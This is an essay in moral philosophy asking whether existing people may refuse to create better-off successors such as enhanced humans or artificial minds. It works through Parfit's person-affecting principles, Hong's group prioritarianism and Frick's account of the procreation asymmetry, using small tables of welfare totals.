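# May people refuse to create successors who would make the world better?

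## What exactly would people be refusing?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live and who they will be, such as whether to have another child or how far to limit climate change. Another such choice is whether to create successors, meaning beings who would have better lives than humans have and would live after, alongside or instead of ordinary human descendants. They might be children, enhanced humans or artificial minds. If the world would be better with them in it, may existing people still refuse to create them?

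The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar choice in an unfinished paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017). He imagined that people discover how to live for a thousand years, by a method that makes them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends once they have all died. Would that be bad, and would these people have acted wrongly?

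Some pessimists deny that the end of history would be bad, because they think most lives contain so much suffering that it would be wrong to inflict one on anybody. Parfit thought this fairly plausible of earlier centuries, but he expected later generations to be able to prevent most human suffering. It is harder to answer the optimists who think most lives are worth living but still deny that the end of history would be bad. They argue that it would be bad for nobody, since the last generation get their thousand years and the people who would have followed never exist to lose anything.

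Parfit answered yes to both questions. Given what later people could achieve over the next million or billion years, on Earth and elsewhere in the galaxy, he thought it would likely be very much worse if there were no later people. He also gave the more exact reason that the thousand-year lives would be very much less good for those who lived them than humanity's survival would be for the very many people who would have come later. Temkin (2008), in *Is living longer living better?*, considered a similar trade-off and also favoured "ongoing reproduction over immortality", though he had practical and social worries about very long lives that Parfit's case leaves out.

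In the story, the people who end history each gain some nine centuries by doing so, they all agree to it, and they give up every later life of any kind. Someone who thinks they did nothing wrong might be responding to any of these features, so we have to consider each one separately to judge a refusal to create successors.

### Reasons from interests and reasons from outcomes

Someone's personal reasons come from what an act or principle would do to her or to people close to her. Impersonal reasons come from how good or bad an outcome is, whoever enjoys or suffers it; Parfit often called them "impartial". The two kinds of reason conflict in a case from Parfit (2002), *What We Could Rationally Will*. Collapsing wreckage has trapped you and a stranger named Black, and the rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. You have a personal reason to want them to save your leg, but you also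 have an impersonal reason to want them to save Black, because dying is much worse than losing a leg.

Parfit thought you could rationally choose either, because you have sufficient reasons for each choice and decisive reasons for neither. Decisive reasons would make every other choice irrational. He thought this situation was common. In *Conflicting reasons*, Parfit (2016) held that there are only imprecise truths about how strong impartial moral reasons and self-interested reasons are relative to each other. On his view, impartial moral reasons decisively outweigh many self-interested reasons, but people often have sufficient self-interested reasons to do what makes things go worse, and sometimes to act wrongly. So even if existing people could rationally refuse to create successors, refusing might still be wrong.

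The optimists who see nothing bad in the end of history rely instead on a person-affecting view. On this view, an outcome can be worse, or an act wrong, only because of what it does to particular people, so nothing is bad unless it is bad for someone. The view does not favour the person choosing. Black's death would be bad for Black, so a person-affecting moralist can still tell you to give up your leg to prevent it.

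In an early paper, *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit distinguishes two wordings of a utilitarian principle. The impersonal wording is that people should increase happiness, and the person-affecting wording is that it is better to do what affects people for the better. They give different answers when a choice determines who will exist. Suppose a woman has an illness that would give any child she conceives now a handicap, but the illness will be gone in two months. If she conceives now, her child will have a life worth living. That child could not have been born healthier, because if she had waited, she would have had a different child. The impersonal wording can therefore imply that she should wait, but the person-affecting wording gives no objection on the child's behalf to her conceiving now.

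McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, distinguished a narrow and a broad version of the restriction to effects on people. On the narrow version, an act is worse for people only if it is worse for some actual person, living now or later, who can therefore complain on her own behalf. On the broad version, it is enough that a different act would have done people more good, even if those who would have gained never exist. The broad version counts against ending history only if a person can gain by coming into existence with a life worth living. Parfit, following McMahan, called this gain an existential benefit. Parfit's complaint against the thousand-year lives takes the broad form, since he explained why the outcome is bad in terms of what is good for people, by comparing what the last generation would get with what later people would have got.

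### A worse outcome and a wrong act

The optimists' answer contains two principles, which Parfit stated separately. According to the Narrow Telic Principle, one outcome cannot be worse than another if it would be worse for no one. The Narrow Deontic Principle makes a similar claim about acts, that only those that are worse for somebody can be wrong. Parfit rejected both, but one can reject the first and keep the second. David Boonin, as Parfit reads him, agrees that some choices make things go much worse without being worse for anyone, but denies that those choices are wrong. Boonin likens them to keeping a fairly small sum that an aid agency could have used to save a distant child. Most people think it would be better to give the money, but most do not think it wrong to keep it.

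In *Population axiology*, Greaves defines an axiology as an ordering of states of affairs from better to worse overall, and argues that any plausible moral theory needs one, even if the theory does not tell people always to bring about the best outcome. Such a theory can add side-constraints, which forbid some ways of bringing about good results. It can also add a prerogative, which permits people to give their own interests more weight than those interests have from an impartial standpoint. Greaves notes that someone can think an extra happy child makes the world better without concluding that anyone is obliged to have such a child.

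People might even have a duty to choose the worse outcome. In one of Parfit's later examples, Jack is seventy and about to die. We can either give him another year or make the next person to exist Jane, who would live to eighty, instead of Sally, who would live to sixty. Parfit had no doubt that Jane's twenty additional years would make the outcome better, but he found it fairly plausible that we ought to save Jack, much as parents ought to save their own children over a larger number of strangers. A generation that refused to create successors could appeal to a similar belief while admitting that it was making the world worse.

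### Four possible futures

A small example keeps these distinctions in view. Ten people exist, and they can bring about one of four futures.

| Option | The 10 existing people | Who comes after them | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| END | 80 each | no one | 800 |
| ORDINARY | 80 each | 10 human descendants at 80 | 1,600 |
| COSTLY | 60 each | 100 successors at 200 | 20,600 |
| COSTLESS | 80 each | 100 successors at 200 | 20,800 |

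Each number represents how well a whole life goes for the person who lives it, and zero is the threshold at which a life becomes worth living. As is usual in the field, the example assumes that nothing else of value differs between the options. The last column adds up welfare, and philosophers dispute whether a larger total always makes a better world. Someone who cared about average welfare would also rank the two futures with successors highest, at about 187 for COSTLY and 189 for COSTLESS, but would rank END and ORDINARY equally, at 80.

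In COSTLY, personal reasons conflict directly with impersonal ones. Each of the ten would lose 20 points, for a total of 200, and the successors' lives would contain 20,000. If the ten may refuse, a personal reason can justify refusing even when the impersonal reason against it is, by simple addition, a hundred times as large. The ten might argue that they could reasonably reject any principle requiring such a loss, which is T. M. Scanlon's test of wrongness.

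In COSTLESS, the ten keep everything they would have had. Creating the successors is against nobody's interests, so the only question is whether the goodness of an outcome can by itself oblige anyone to produce it. Derek Shiller's argument for letting better-off artificial beings replace humanity is close to this option, since he assumes that existing people would lose little. Under the Narrow Deontic Principle, choosing END cannot be wrong, because it gives the ten as much welfare as they could have had under any option and so is worse for no one. Choosing ORDINARY cannot be wrong either, since its human descendants exist in no other future and so could not have been better off.

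The thousand-year case looks most like a choice between END and COSTLY, because the people in it are better off if nobody comes after them. It has no counterpart to ORDINARY, because Parfit's people cannot take the long lives and also have descendants. The case therefore cannot settle how to judge a generation that turns down successors in order to have human children.

That generation is in a different position from one that chooses END. Choosing END leaves nobody after the ten, so Parfit's objection about the lives that a surviving humanity could have applies in full. Choosing ORDINARY leaves ten further people with lives worth living, who exist only because of the refusal and might well be glad of it. Critics also cannot accuse these refusers of ending human history. If the successors are not human, human history stops in COSTLY and COSTLESS, where the successors replace ordinary descendants,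 and continues in ORDINARY. One could also imagine a case where successors are added without replacing anyone. The ten stay at 80, and ten human descendants at 80 live alongside a hundred successors at 200, for a total of 21,600. The wish to have human descendants would be no reason to refuse that option, unless the refusers also objected to humans living alongside successors.

ORDINARY and COSTLESS differ in both how many later people there are and how well they live. Anyone unsure whether more happy people make a world better can reduce the number of successors to ten, each still at 200, for a total of 2,800. Parfit expected most people to agree that, if the same number of people would exist either way, it is better if they are the ones with lives more worth living. He expected much less agreement that extra people are good in themselves.

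What people may refuse also depends on their other options. Parfit thought that the other options available could affect whether an act was right, but not how good an outcome was. Risking one's life to save a stranger is admirable, but nobody has to do it. If someone could save two strangers at the same risk, however, it would be wrong to take the risk and save only one. By the same reasoning, the ten might be free to turn down COSTLY, but if they accepted the drop to 60, they might not be free to create only ten successors when they could create a hundred without losing any more. A generation entitled to refuse COSTLY would also need a different defence for refusing COSTLESS, since it could no longer appeal to what it would lose.

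### One person, a generation, and other people's plans

It usually matters who is refusing, but in Parfit's story it does not matter much because everybody makes the same choice. Suppose that COSTLY results from each of the ten raising ten successors, and that the work takes 20 points from the life of whoever does it.

If one of them declines to take part, she stays at 80, the other nine fall to 60, and 90 successors come into existence. The total is 18,620, which is 1,980 less than if she had taken part. She has made the future smaller, but it is still large, and she has interfered with nobody. Her position resembles that of someone who decides not to have children.

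If all ten refuse, no successors exist. The total falls by 19,800 if nobody comes after the ten, which is ten times the effect of the single refusal, and by 19,000 if they have ordinary descendants. They may have voted on it, or each may have decided privately without considering the total. We can also ask whether a freedom that each person has individually is one that everyone may use at once. Parfit had a related worry. A generation might be justified in saving present people from harm when it could have saved future people from greater harm. But if each later generation did the same, together they could repeatedly lower the quality of life until they had wrecked the Earth.

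Stopping others from creating successors is different from refusing to help. Suppose nine of the ten are willing to let their welfare fall from 80 to 60 for the sake of the successors, and the tenth prevents them. The nine are better off as a result, but she has overridden their choice and needs to justify doing so. If she had only stayed out of the project, she would have needed to justify only withholding her own help.

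She might object that the successors would change the world she lives in without her consent. Parfit discussed a principle that would support her, the Veto Principle, on which it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they do not consent, or would not consent if they had the chance. He called it clearly false. A person does not need a rival's consent to marry someone the rival loves, or an author's consent to advise a publisher against the author's book. He added that when an act affects several people, there is often nothing that all of them would accept, so every option is wrong under the principle. This is true of the ten, since the tenth does not consent to the successors and the other nine do not consent to her preventing them. If she has a right to stop the others, it must come from something besides her dissent, such as a harm that the successors would do her, but in COSTLESS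 she suffers no loss of welfare.

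## Would a world with the successors really be better?

In COSTLY, the ten existing people each give up 20 points so that a hundred successors can live at 200, which makes the total much higher than in ORDINARY. The ten could defend a refusal by denying that outcomes should be ranked by their totals. If the correct ranking does not put COSTLY above ORDINARY, they may have no impersonal reason to create the successors, and the size of their own loss hardly matters.

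In 1974, Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument against judging a world only by its total welfare. He imagined a utility monster, a being that always gains far more welfare from a resource than others lose by giving it up. Anyone who cares only about total welfare would have to give the monster everything, and Nozick thought this absurd enough to count against utilitarianism.

In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell offers two explanations of why Nozick's utility monster seems so damning for utilitarianism. The first is that readers fail to imagine the case. There may be a ceiling on how well a life can go. Trading fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred years or instant death would seem irrational, which suggests that a hundred extra years are not worth twice as much as fifty. A creature under such a ceiling would gain little from everyone else's ruin, so a utilitarian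 would also refuse to feed it. The second explanation is that the case draws on prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Chappell infers this from a different monster, which is unkillable, very long-lived and in constant agony, since suffering has no comparable limit. Unowned resources that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this monster a year of torture. Chappell finds it plausible that the monster should get all of them, even though one individual's interests would then outweigh everyone else's.

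Neither explanation helps the ten much. There are many successors, so none of them needs an unimaginably good life. Even if welfare above 80 counted for nothing, COSTLY would still score 8,600, compared with 1,600 for ORDINARY. Prioritarians also have to rank COSTLY higher.

### Replacing humans one at a time

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, assumes that sacrificing all humanity to the monster would be wrong, and looks for a ranking of outcomes consistent with that. His monsters are artificial minds that Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman call super-beneficiaries, or "supers". He assumes that the resources for one happy human life could support ten supers, each with a hundred times that human's welfare. He then states a principle, Beneficent Replacement, that a population would be better if it had ten such supers in place of one happy human and were otherwise the same.

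Hong compares a series of possible future populations. In the first, all the universe's resources support a hundred humans. Each later population has one fewer human and ten more supers, until the last has a thousand supers and no humans. By the principle, each population is better than the one before it. "Better than" is normally transitive, meaning that if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A. So the all-super population is better than the all-human one and every mixture in between. The argument involves no killing, because the humans missing from later populations never live in those futures.

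Anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject transitivity or find a step that fails to improve the world. On most familiar rankings, every step improves it. If a happy human life counts as 1 and each of the ten supers who replace it counts as 100, a swap adds 999 to total welfare and also raises the average. Prioritarians give less weight to gains for people who are better off, for example by taking the square root of each person's welfare before adding up the results. The human then contributes 1 and each super contributes 10, so a swap still exchanges 1 for 100. Hong adds that ignoring all welfare above the human maximum would not help, because ten lives at the maximum are better than one.

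Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above that level. Someone who holds such a view can reject a swap only by setting the level above 111 times the welfare of a happy human, which is higher than the supers can reach. Hong points out that anyone who sets it that high ought to favour extinction.

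The four futures come out in much the same way. The critical level here is 50.

| Option | Total | Average | Square-root prioritarian | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| END | 800 | 80 | 89 | 300 |
| ORDINARY | 1,600 | 80 | 179 | 600 |
| COSTLY | 20,600 | 187 | 1,492 | 15,100 |
| COSTLESS | 20,800 | 189 | 1,504 | 15,300 |

Prioritarianism shrinks COSTLY's lead over ORDINARY from about thirteen times to about eight, but doesn't reverse it. ORDINARY ranks above COSTLY only if the critical level exceeds 211, and at that level every life in the table makes the world worse, so END ranks first.

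Some theorists prefer a compromise between the total and the average. The variable-value formula that Greaves describes multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that rises ever more slowly towards a limit. COSTLY has both a higher average and more people than ORDINARY, so it ranks higher whatever the exact shape of the function. Another proposal, which *Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill 2023) treats more favourably than most, replaces the critical level with a range. Adding a life within the range makes the world neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good as before. If the range is 0 to 100, END and ORDINARY cannot be ranked against each other, because the ten descendants have a welfare of 80. The successors have a welfare of 200, well above the range, and both futures that contain them remain better than ORDINARY.

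This agreement is unusual in population ethics. The standard objection to the total view is that it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, on which any world of excellent lives is worse than some vastly larger world where every life is barely worth living. People who find that intolerable object to trading quality for quantity. The ten would not be making that trade, since the successors are both more numerous and better off than the people they would replace.

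The rankings do differ on whether there should also be human descendants. Adding ten descendants at 80 to COSTLESS raises the total but lowers the average from 189 to 180. So on the average view, having successors without human descendants is better than having both. Hong finds that on variable-value views too, once there are enough happy supers, adding more humans would make the world worse even if it made no one else worse off. A critic could reasonably count that against averaging, but it is not a reason to leave the successors out.

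### Better for whom?

Person-affecting views look more promising. Their central idea, which Arrhenius (2009) puts as a slogan in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Hong distinguishes strong and weak versions. On a strong view, one world cannot be better or worse than another overall unless some person is better or worse off in it. On a weak view, this restriction applies to only one of several respects in which worlds can be better or worse.

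On a strong view, Beneficent Replacement fails if existing with a good life is not better for a person than never existing. The supers would not gain from the replacement, since they would otherwise not have existed, and neither would anyone else. On Parfit's Wide Principle, which counts existential benefits, the replacement would still count as an improvement.

Hong shows that if a swap does not improve the world, it does not leave the world equally good either. Suppose that a swap creates a super called Siri, and that we could have given her a hundred times more welfare without making anyone else worse off. The world with the happier Siri is better than the world with the less happy Siri. So if the world with the less happy Siri were exactly as good as the world without her, the world with the happier Siri would have to be better than the world without her. On a strong view it cannot be,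 because nobody is better off in it. The worlds before and after a swap must therefore be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

This protects humanity in an odd way. The existing people all have 80 in END, ORDINARY and COSTLESS, and nobody else exists in more than one of the three, so on a strong view these futures are incomparable. The ten would not make the world worse by turning down COSTLESS, but they also could not claim to make it better by having human descendants, or by letting anyone follow them at all. *Population Ethics* objects that if flourishing lives add nothing, there is no apparent way to prefer a flourishing universe to a barren rock, and that a view with that result is too nihilistic to take seriously.

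Several person-affecting views rank COSTLY last because the ten existing people lose something in it. Greaves describes one on which we should minimise harm, where a person's harm in an outcome is the gap between her welfare there and the most she could have had in any available outcome. The total harm is 200 in COSTLY, 20 for each existing person, and zero in the other three futures. This ranking suits the refusers best, since it makes COSTLY worse than ORDINARY and COSTLESS only equal to ORDINARY.

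Unfortunately, the ranking depends on which other options are available. Suppose that a fifth option would give the same hundred successors 300 each. Every successor in COSTLESS would then fall short of her best possible life by 100, for a total harm of 10,000, and COSTLESS would become far worse than END, though neither future has changed. Greaves thinks it arguably implausible that we should avoid creating people with very good lives merely because their lives could have been better still. The harm-minimising view also implies that any two future populations with no members in common are equally good if nobody else is affected and each person has the best life open to her. A hundred blissful successors would then be no better than a hundred different successors with dull lives.

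We can avoid ranking COSTLY last if we accept that more outcomes are incomparable. On the theory in Bader's *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, as Hong and Greaves report it, we can compare two populations only if they are the same size. ORDINARY has twenty people and COSTLY has a hundred and ten, so neither is better, even though the ten existing people are worse off in COSTLY. But if the ten can create only ten successors, the two futures have the same size, and the one with successors is better, by 2,800 to 1,600 if the successors cost nothing and by 2,600 to 1,600 if each existing person still loses 20. So the theory supports the refusal only when the number of successors differs from the number of descendants they would replace.

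Greaves has a more general objection to incomparability on this scale. If adding one person turned everybody else's life from bliss into hell, Bader's theory would imply that the resulting world was not worse, because the two populations differ in size. That is very hard to believe.

Weak views avoid such results, but they still allow that replacing humans could make the world better. Hong illustrates these views with a version of Parfit's case about using up the environment. If we conserve, present and future people each have a welfare of 100. If we exploit, present people have 110, and different future people have 50. Exploiting is worse for nobody, yet conserving seems better. On a weak view it can be, because it does better in some other respect, such as total or average welfare. By the same reasoning, each swap of a human for ten supers may make the world better overall without making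 it better for anyone.

### Counting humanity as a group

Hong's own proposal applies the prioritarian idea to groups: welfare does more good when it goes to a group that has less of it. He thinks this explains judgments that seem to have little to do with the sum of individual welfare. Suppose we can keep a habitat where a hundred polar bears each enjoy 5 units of welfare a year, or build a shopping mall there that gives each of a thousand humans one extra unit. The mall adds more welfare, but many people would think it worse to wipe out the bears. Hong prefers his explanation of this judgment to the claim that biodiversity is valuable in itself.

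He calls this view group prioritarianism. With two groups, the goodness of a population is

O = g(total welfare of the supers) + g(total welfare of the humans)

where g flattens as welfare rises. The more welfare the supers already have, the less an extra super contributes. If g flattens fast enough, at some point it becomes better to keep a human than to swap her for ten supers, and Beneficent Replacement is false.

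Suppose each percentage point of the universe's resources produces one unit of welfare for humans or a thousand for supers. If g is the square root, goodness is √x + √(1000y), where x is the humans' percentage, y is the supers' percentage, and x + y = 100. Goodness is greatest when an extra bit of resources would do as much good for humans as for supers, which happens when y is a thousand times x. Humans then get about 0.1% of the resources. If supers were ten thousand times as efficient as humans, humans would get about 0.01%.

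If g is the natural logarithm instead, humans get half. The logarithm of 1000y is the logarithm of y plus a constant, so the supers' efficiency does not affect the split. This equal split forgoes about half of the total welfare the supers could have enjoyed with everything. Hong does not choose between the two functions, so his theory supports anything from a near-total handover to an equal split.

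Whether the square-root version keeps any humans depends on the size of the population. In a universe with room for ten billion humans, keeping a tenth of a percent would leave about ten million, which most people would accept as human survival. But in Hong's illustrative series, which starts with a hundred humans, the square-root version never rejects a swap. The score is about 315.6 with one human left and 316.2 after she is replaced. The series has to start with more than 250 humans before the final swap makes things worse. Even with a large population, losing humanity lowers the score only slightly. In the percentage example, the best division scores only about 0.05% higher than total replacement. A sharper curve would make the loss count for more, but the only reason to prefer one seems to be that it gives the result we wanted.

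The formula also gives the ten no objection to COSTLY. With square roots, END scores 28, ORDINARY 40, COSTLY 166 and COSTLESS 170. Group prioritarianism therefore opposes replacing humanity completely once there are successors who could share the universe with it, but the formula by itself favours creating them. A future in which ten human descendants live alongside the hundred successors scores 181, which beats COSTLESS, but the total view also ranks that future higher. The two views differ when humans and successors compete for resources. If the resources for those ten descendants could support more successors instead, the total view would favour the additional successors if there were more than four of them, and the square-root version of Hong's view would do so if there were more than seventeen. At Hong's own rate of ten supers to each human there would be a hundred, so both views would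 favour the successors.

Hong adds the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, on which populations that contain different groups are incomparable, because the formula alone would sometimes count creating a new group as an improvement. Imagine a single group with 1,000 units of welfare. If we oppressed its bald members slightly, so that they became a group of their own, there would be two groups with just under 500 units each. Their square roots add up to about 44.7, compared with 31.6 for the original group, so the formula would count this as an improvement, even though oppressing people in this way cannot make the world better.

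This addition removes the case for creating successors, as Hong intended. ORDINARY contains only humans and COSTLY contains humans and successors, so the principle overrides the scores of 40 and 166 and makes the two incomparable. But humanity already exists, and its members count among the people of any future we can choose. A future in which supers share the world with humans therefore contains the same groups as one in which supers arrive and humans die out, and Hong can say that extinction is worse. The ten do not make the world worse by refusing, but they would not make it worse by creating the successors either. A drawback of the principle, which Hong admits, is that splitting a group by oppression would no longer make the world worse.

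Hong considers a weaker principle that treats effects on groups as one consideration among several. This principle would let us condemn the oppression, but the supers' vast welfare might then outweigh the loss of humanity. It is hard to see a reason for choosing the strong principle here except that it protects humans, and he acknowledges that he chooses it in the interests of humanity.

### Which groups count?

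The implications of Hong's view depend on how we group people. If each person is a group of one, the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism. If humans and supers form one group, it becomes the total view, or whatever other view we use to measure a group's welfare. Hong suggests that a grouping matters when it helps to explain large differences in welfare, as race and sex often do but surnames do not. By this test, the grouping into humans and supers would easily matter.

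A critic might ask about the group of people who have exactly as much welfare as Bob. Hong replies that this is a problem for a theory of groups, not for the ranking. He compares his position with David Lewis's account of statements about what would have happened if things had been different, which relies on the similarity of possible worlds. Lewis used our judgments about these statements to decide which similarities matter. Hong likewise asks whether it would be better to give people welfare just because they belong to Bob's group. It obviously would not, so the group does not count.

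The method is reasonable, but it makes the argument for humanity less independent than it appears, because we decide whether humans count as a group partly by asking whether it would be better to reserve something for them. A person who sees nothing special in human survival will answer no, and the theory gives her no reason to change her mind. The method also gives unclear results when the successors resemble us. Enhanced humans, for example, might count as human. COSTLY would then contain the same single group as ORDINARY, so the two would be comparable, and COSTLY would be far better, at 144 to 40 with square roots.

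Parfit objected that the average view would require us to study ancient Egypt before deciding whether to have children. If the ancient Egyptians were very happy, adding people who would lower the average could be wrong. Hong's view also makes history relevant. If two equally well-off people want a chocolate bar and one of them is Egyptian, we might have to know how well past Egyptians lived before deciding who should get it. Hong accepts this because he thinks reparations are owed for past injustice even when present welfare is equal. He also notes that his view, unlike the average view, never implies that adding happy people makes the world worse.

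The other objection worries Hong more. Suppose there are a few very rich royals and an enormous mass of people whose lives are barely worth living. A scarce resource could either double the welfare of everyone in the mass or create one more royal with a mediocre life. The mass is so large that its total welfare exceeds the royals', so if g flattens fast enough, Hong's view favours the extra royal. (Neither of his sample functions flattens fast enough. With the logarithm, doubling a group's welfare always adds about 0.69, and one mediocre royal adds much less.) He suggests measuring a group's welfare with a variable-value formula, so that numbers count for less. Otherwise he would accept the result, because he thinks a view that always favoured the masses might require us to give everything to insects.

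### From a better world to a duty

Hong needs an unusual ranking because he assumes consequentialism, the view that what people ought to do depends only on how good the consequences would be. Given that assumption, anyone who thinks it wrong to replace humanity must reject the rankings on which replacement is better. Hong does not claim that consequentialism is true, and he grants that there may be non-consequentialist reasons against replacing humanity. He wants a defence of humanity that utilitarians and other consequentialists can accept.

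People who do not start from consequentialism have less need of group prioritarianism. The ten can accept every number in the table and still deny that they must give up 20 points each, but they would then have to explain what overrides the impersonal reason to create the successors. Talking about acts instead of outcomes would not free them from the puzzles of population ethics either. Greaves cites proofs that no ranking of outcomes can satisfy all the conditions that seem compelling, and notes that similar proofs apply to principles about which outcome a person ought to choose, even for someone who thinks that no outcome is better than another.

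## Does refusing wrong the successors who never exist?

The ten might accept that the futures with successors are better and still ask whom they would wrong by refusing. Parfit called the principle that an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone who exists or will exist the No Complainants Claim. If the ten refuse, the successors never exist, so refusing wrongs none of them. Under this principle, refusing is wrong only if it wrongs an existing person or a human descendant.

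This principle is easier to accept than the Narrow Deontic Principle, because an act can wrong people without being worse for them. Parfit thought some of the clearest examples of such acts were wrongs to the dead. He granted that the No Complainants Claim had moral as well as psychological force, since on a theory like Scanlon's we can hardly owe anything to people who never exist.

The idea behind the argument goes back to the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people" (quoted in Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, *Population ethical intuitions*, 2022). Suppose the ten could either raise one member's welfare from 80 to 90 or create a new person with a welfare of 10. Both acts add 10 to the total. But raising the member's welfare improves somebody's life, whereas if the ten don't create the new person, nobody's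 life goes worse than it might have gone.

### Miserable successors

Now suppose the successors would live in constant agony, at −200 each. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to create them. Yet when the ten choose, these successors are merely possible people, just as the happy ones were. If possible people never count, it is hard to see why creating them would be wrong.

Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, finds this problem in David Heyd's view that only the welfare of presently existing people gives us moral reasons. On that view, the ten would have no reason to spare the successors their agony. The No Complainants Claim does better because it covers everyone who ever exists. If the ten created miserable successors, those successors would exist and could complain, but happy successors who are never created could not.

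Actualism is the more general view that the only people whose welfare matters are those who actually exist at some time, given what we do. Frick argues that actualism makes the rightness of an act depend on whether we perform it, so the ten cannot find out whether they may refuse until they have decided. If they refuse, the happy successors are not actual and refusing was permissible. If they create them, the successors are actual, their happiness matters, and refusing would have been wrong.

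The problem is worse when every option is bad. In one of Frick's cases, we must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. It seems right to choose J. But according to actualism, only the suffering of the person we create counts, so whichever one we create, we should have created the other. A defender of the No Complainants Claim can avoid this by saying that J's complaint fails because the alternative was worse suffering for K. She then has to count K's suffering even though K never exists, but this is consistent with her principle, under which the welfare of merely possible people can excuse an act but never make one wrong.

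Frick also considers a view that Ben Bradley has discussed without endorsing, on which everyone's suffering counts but happiness counts only if it belongs to people who will exist whatever we do. As expected, this view implies that successors' happiness gives us no reason to create them, while their suffering gives us a reason not to. But suppose the ten are certain to create a hundred successors, and can choose between a hundred at a welfare level of 200 and a different hundred at 1. On this view, the successors' welfare gives the ten no reason to prefer the first hundred.

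All these views try to explain a pair of judgments called the procreation asymmetry, a label that Frick traces to McMahan. The first is that there is a strong moral reason not to create a person whose life would not be worth living. The second is that there is no moral reason to create a person just because her life would be worth living. *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, a 2024 article in *Utilitas*, repeats Chappell's point that most of us think there is no duty to create happy people, but may well think there is some reason to. If that reason is weak enough, the ten may still refuse, so they do not need the full asymmetry.

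### Reasons that depend on someone's existing

Any defence of the asymmetry must explain why we have reasons to benefit existing people but none to benefit people by creating them. It must also explain why a bad life counts against creating someone when a good life doesn't count in favour. Frick notes that it is not enough to say that harming people is generally worse than failing to benefit them. Our reasons against creating a miserable person seem as strong as our reasons against making an existing person miserable, but creating happy people seems to matter far less than making existing people happy.

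Frick's own explanation starts from a disagreement with utilitarians about how welfare matters. They think there should be as much of it as possible. On that view, improving a life and adding a life are two ways of increasing the total. Frick points out that we don't think of other moral values in this way. We have strong reasons to treat one another justly, but no reason to create people so that there will be more just treatment in the world.

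Frick's main comparison is with promises. You have a reason not to make a promise you won't be able to keep, but no reason to make one merely because you could keep it. The reason to keep a promise depends on your having made it to someone. Frick holds that reasons to benefit a person likewise depend on her existing.

Frick argues for this from the claim that welfare matters because people matter, and that people matter because they have moral status. A person has moral status because of her characteristics, such as being able to have reasons and choose her own ends. Someone who never exists has no characteristics, so she has no moral status, and her lack of a happy life is not a matter of moral concern. If there had been a reason to create her, ignoring it would have been a matter of moral concern, so Frick concludes that there was no such reason.

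For the remaining case, miserable successors, Frick proposes the Threshold Requirement: we have a moral reason to ensure that, if we create a person, her life is at least worth living. We can comply by creating someone with a good life or by creating nobody. When any life we could give her would be miserable, we can comply only by not creating her, so we have a reason not to. When her life would be good, we can comply either way, and the requirement favours neither. Frick compares this to climbing Everest, where lacking a working oxygen mask is a reason to stay at home but having one is no reason to climb.

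The position of the "if" matters. Suppose the requirement were instead that, if we create a person, we have a reason to make her life worth living. We would have that reason only after creating her, so it could not explain why we should not create someone whose life is bound to be miserable.

All four futures open to the ten satisfy the Threshold Requirement, so it gives them no reason to choose one over another. But Frick also thinks that a woman who has decided to have a child has a strong moral reason to have a very happy child instead of a different, moderately happy one, if this is no worse for her. If the same is true of the ten, they could choose END freely, but once they had decided to have ten descendants at 80, they would have a strong reason to have ten successors at 200 instead. So Frick's view is more help to people who want nobody to follow them than to people who want human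 children.

*Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), the later version of Frick's argument, presents his theory as a middle way between narrow person-affecting views and views that count everyone's possible welfare. The theory has several critics. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick conflates whether we have a reason to do something for an individual's own sake, rather than to improve a total, with whether that reason depends on her existing. For example, a couple could want to have a child partly for the child's sake, because she would enjoy her life.

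The argument from moral status has a similar gap. When the ten decline to create miserable successors, nobody exists who is spared anything. Frick still thinks they had a reason to decline, because otherwise miserable people would exist and would matter. But happy successors would also exist and matter if they were created in COSTLESS, so Frick needs to explain why that gives no reason to create them. He can reply that these are only reasons to avoid failing people, but that assumes much of what he needs to prove.

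Aaron (2022) argues that the proposed parallels with procreation, such as promising, also fail. One apparent difference is that keeping a promise seems to matter mainly because breaking it would let somebody down, whereas a happy life is good for the person living it even if nobody was waiting for it. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) also criticise Frick's account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, but they judge it more plausible than earlier ones.

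### Can it be good for someone to exist?

Many philosophers deny that existing can benefit anyone. They reason that a benefit makes a person better off than she would otherwise have been, and that a person who had never existed would not have been worse off, because there would have been no such person. Parfit rejected the claim that a benefit has to make someone better off. Some things are good only by comparison, as a sports team is good if it beats most other teams. But friendship and most other good things in a life are good in themselves, so a life that contains them can be good for the person who lives it even though she would have lost nothing by never existing.

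Parfit thought this was clearer with harms. Suppose that we can either create Sam, who would suffer for all fifty years of his life, or not create him. Creating him would make the outcome worse. Parfit's explanation was that Sam's life would be bad for him and that never existing would not be. It would be odd to say instead that never existing would have been better for Sam, since there would then have been no Sam for it to be better for. Parfit added that if Sam already existed and we filled his life with suffering, we would clearly be harming him. The same suffering would be no less bad for Sam if we caused it by creating him.

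Some people accept that being created can harm someone, as it harmed Sam, but deny that it can benefit anyone. Parfit thought this view could not be true. If Sam's suffering can be bad for him without being worse for him than never existing, a successor's happiness can be good for her in the same way. He thought that our reasons not to harm people may be stronger than our reasons to benefit them, but that this is at most a difference of degree.

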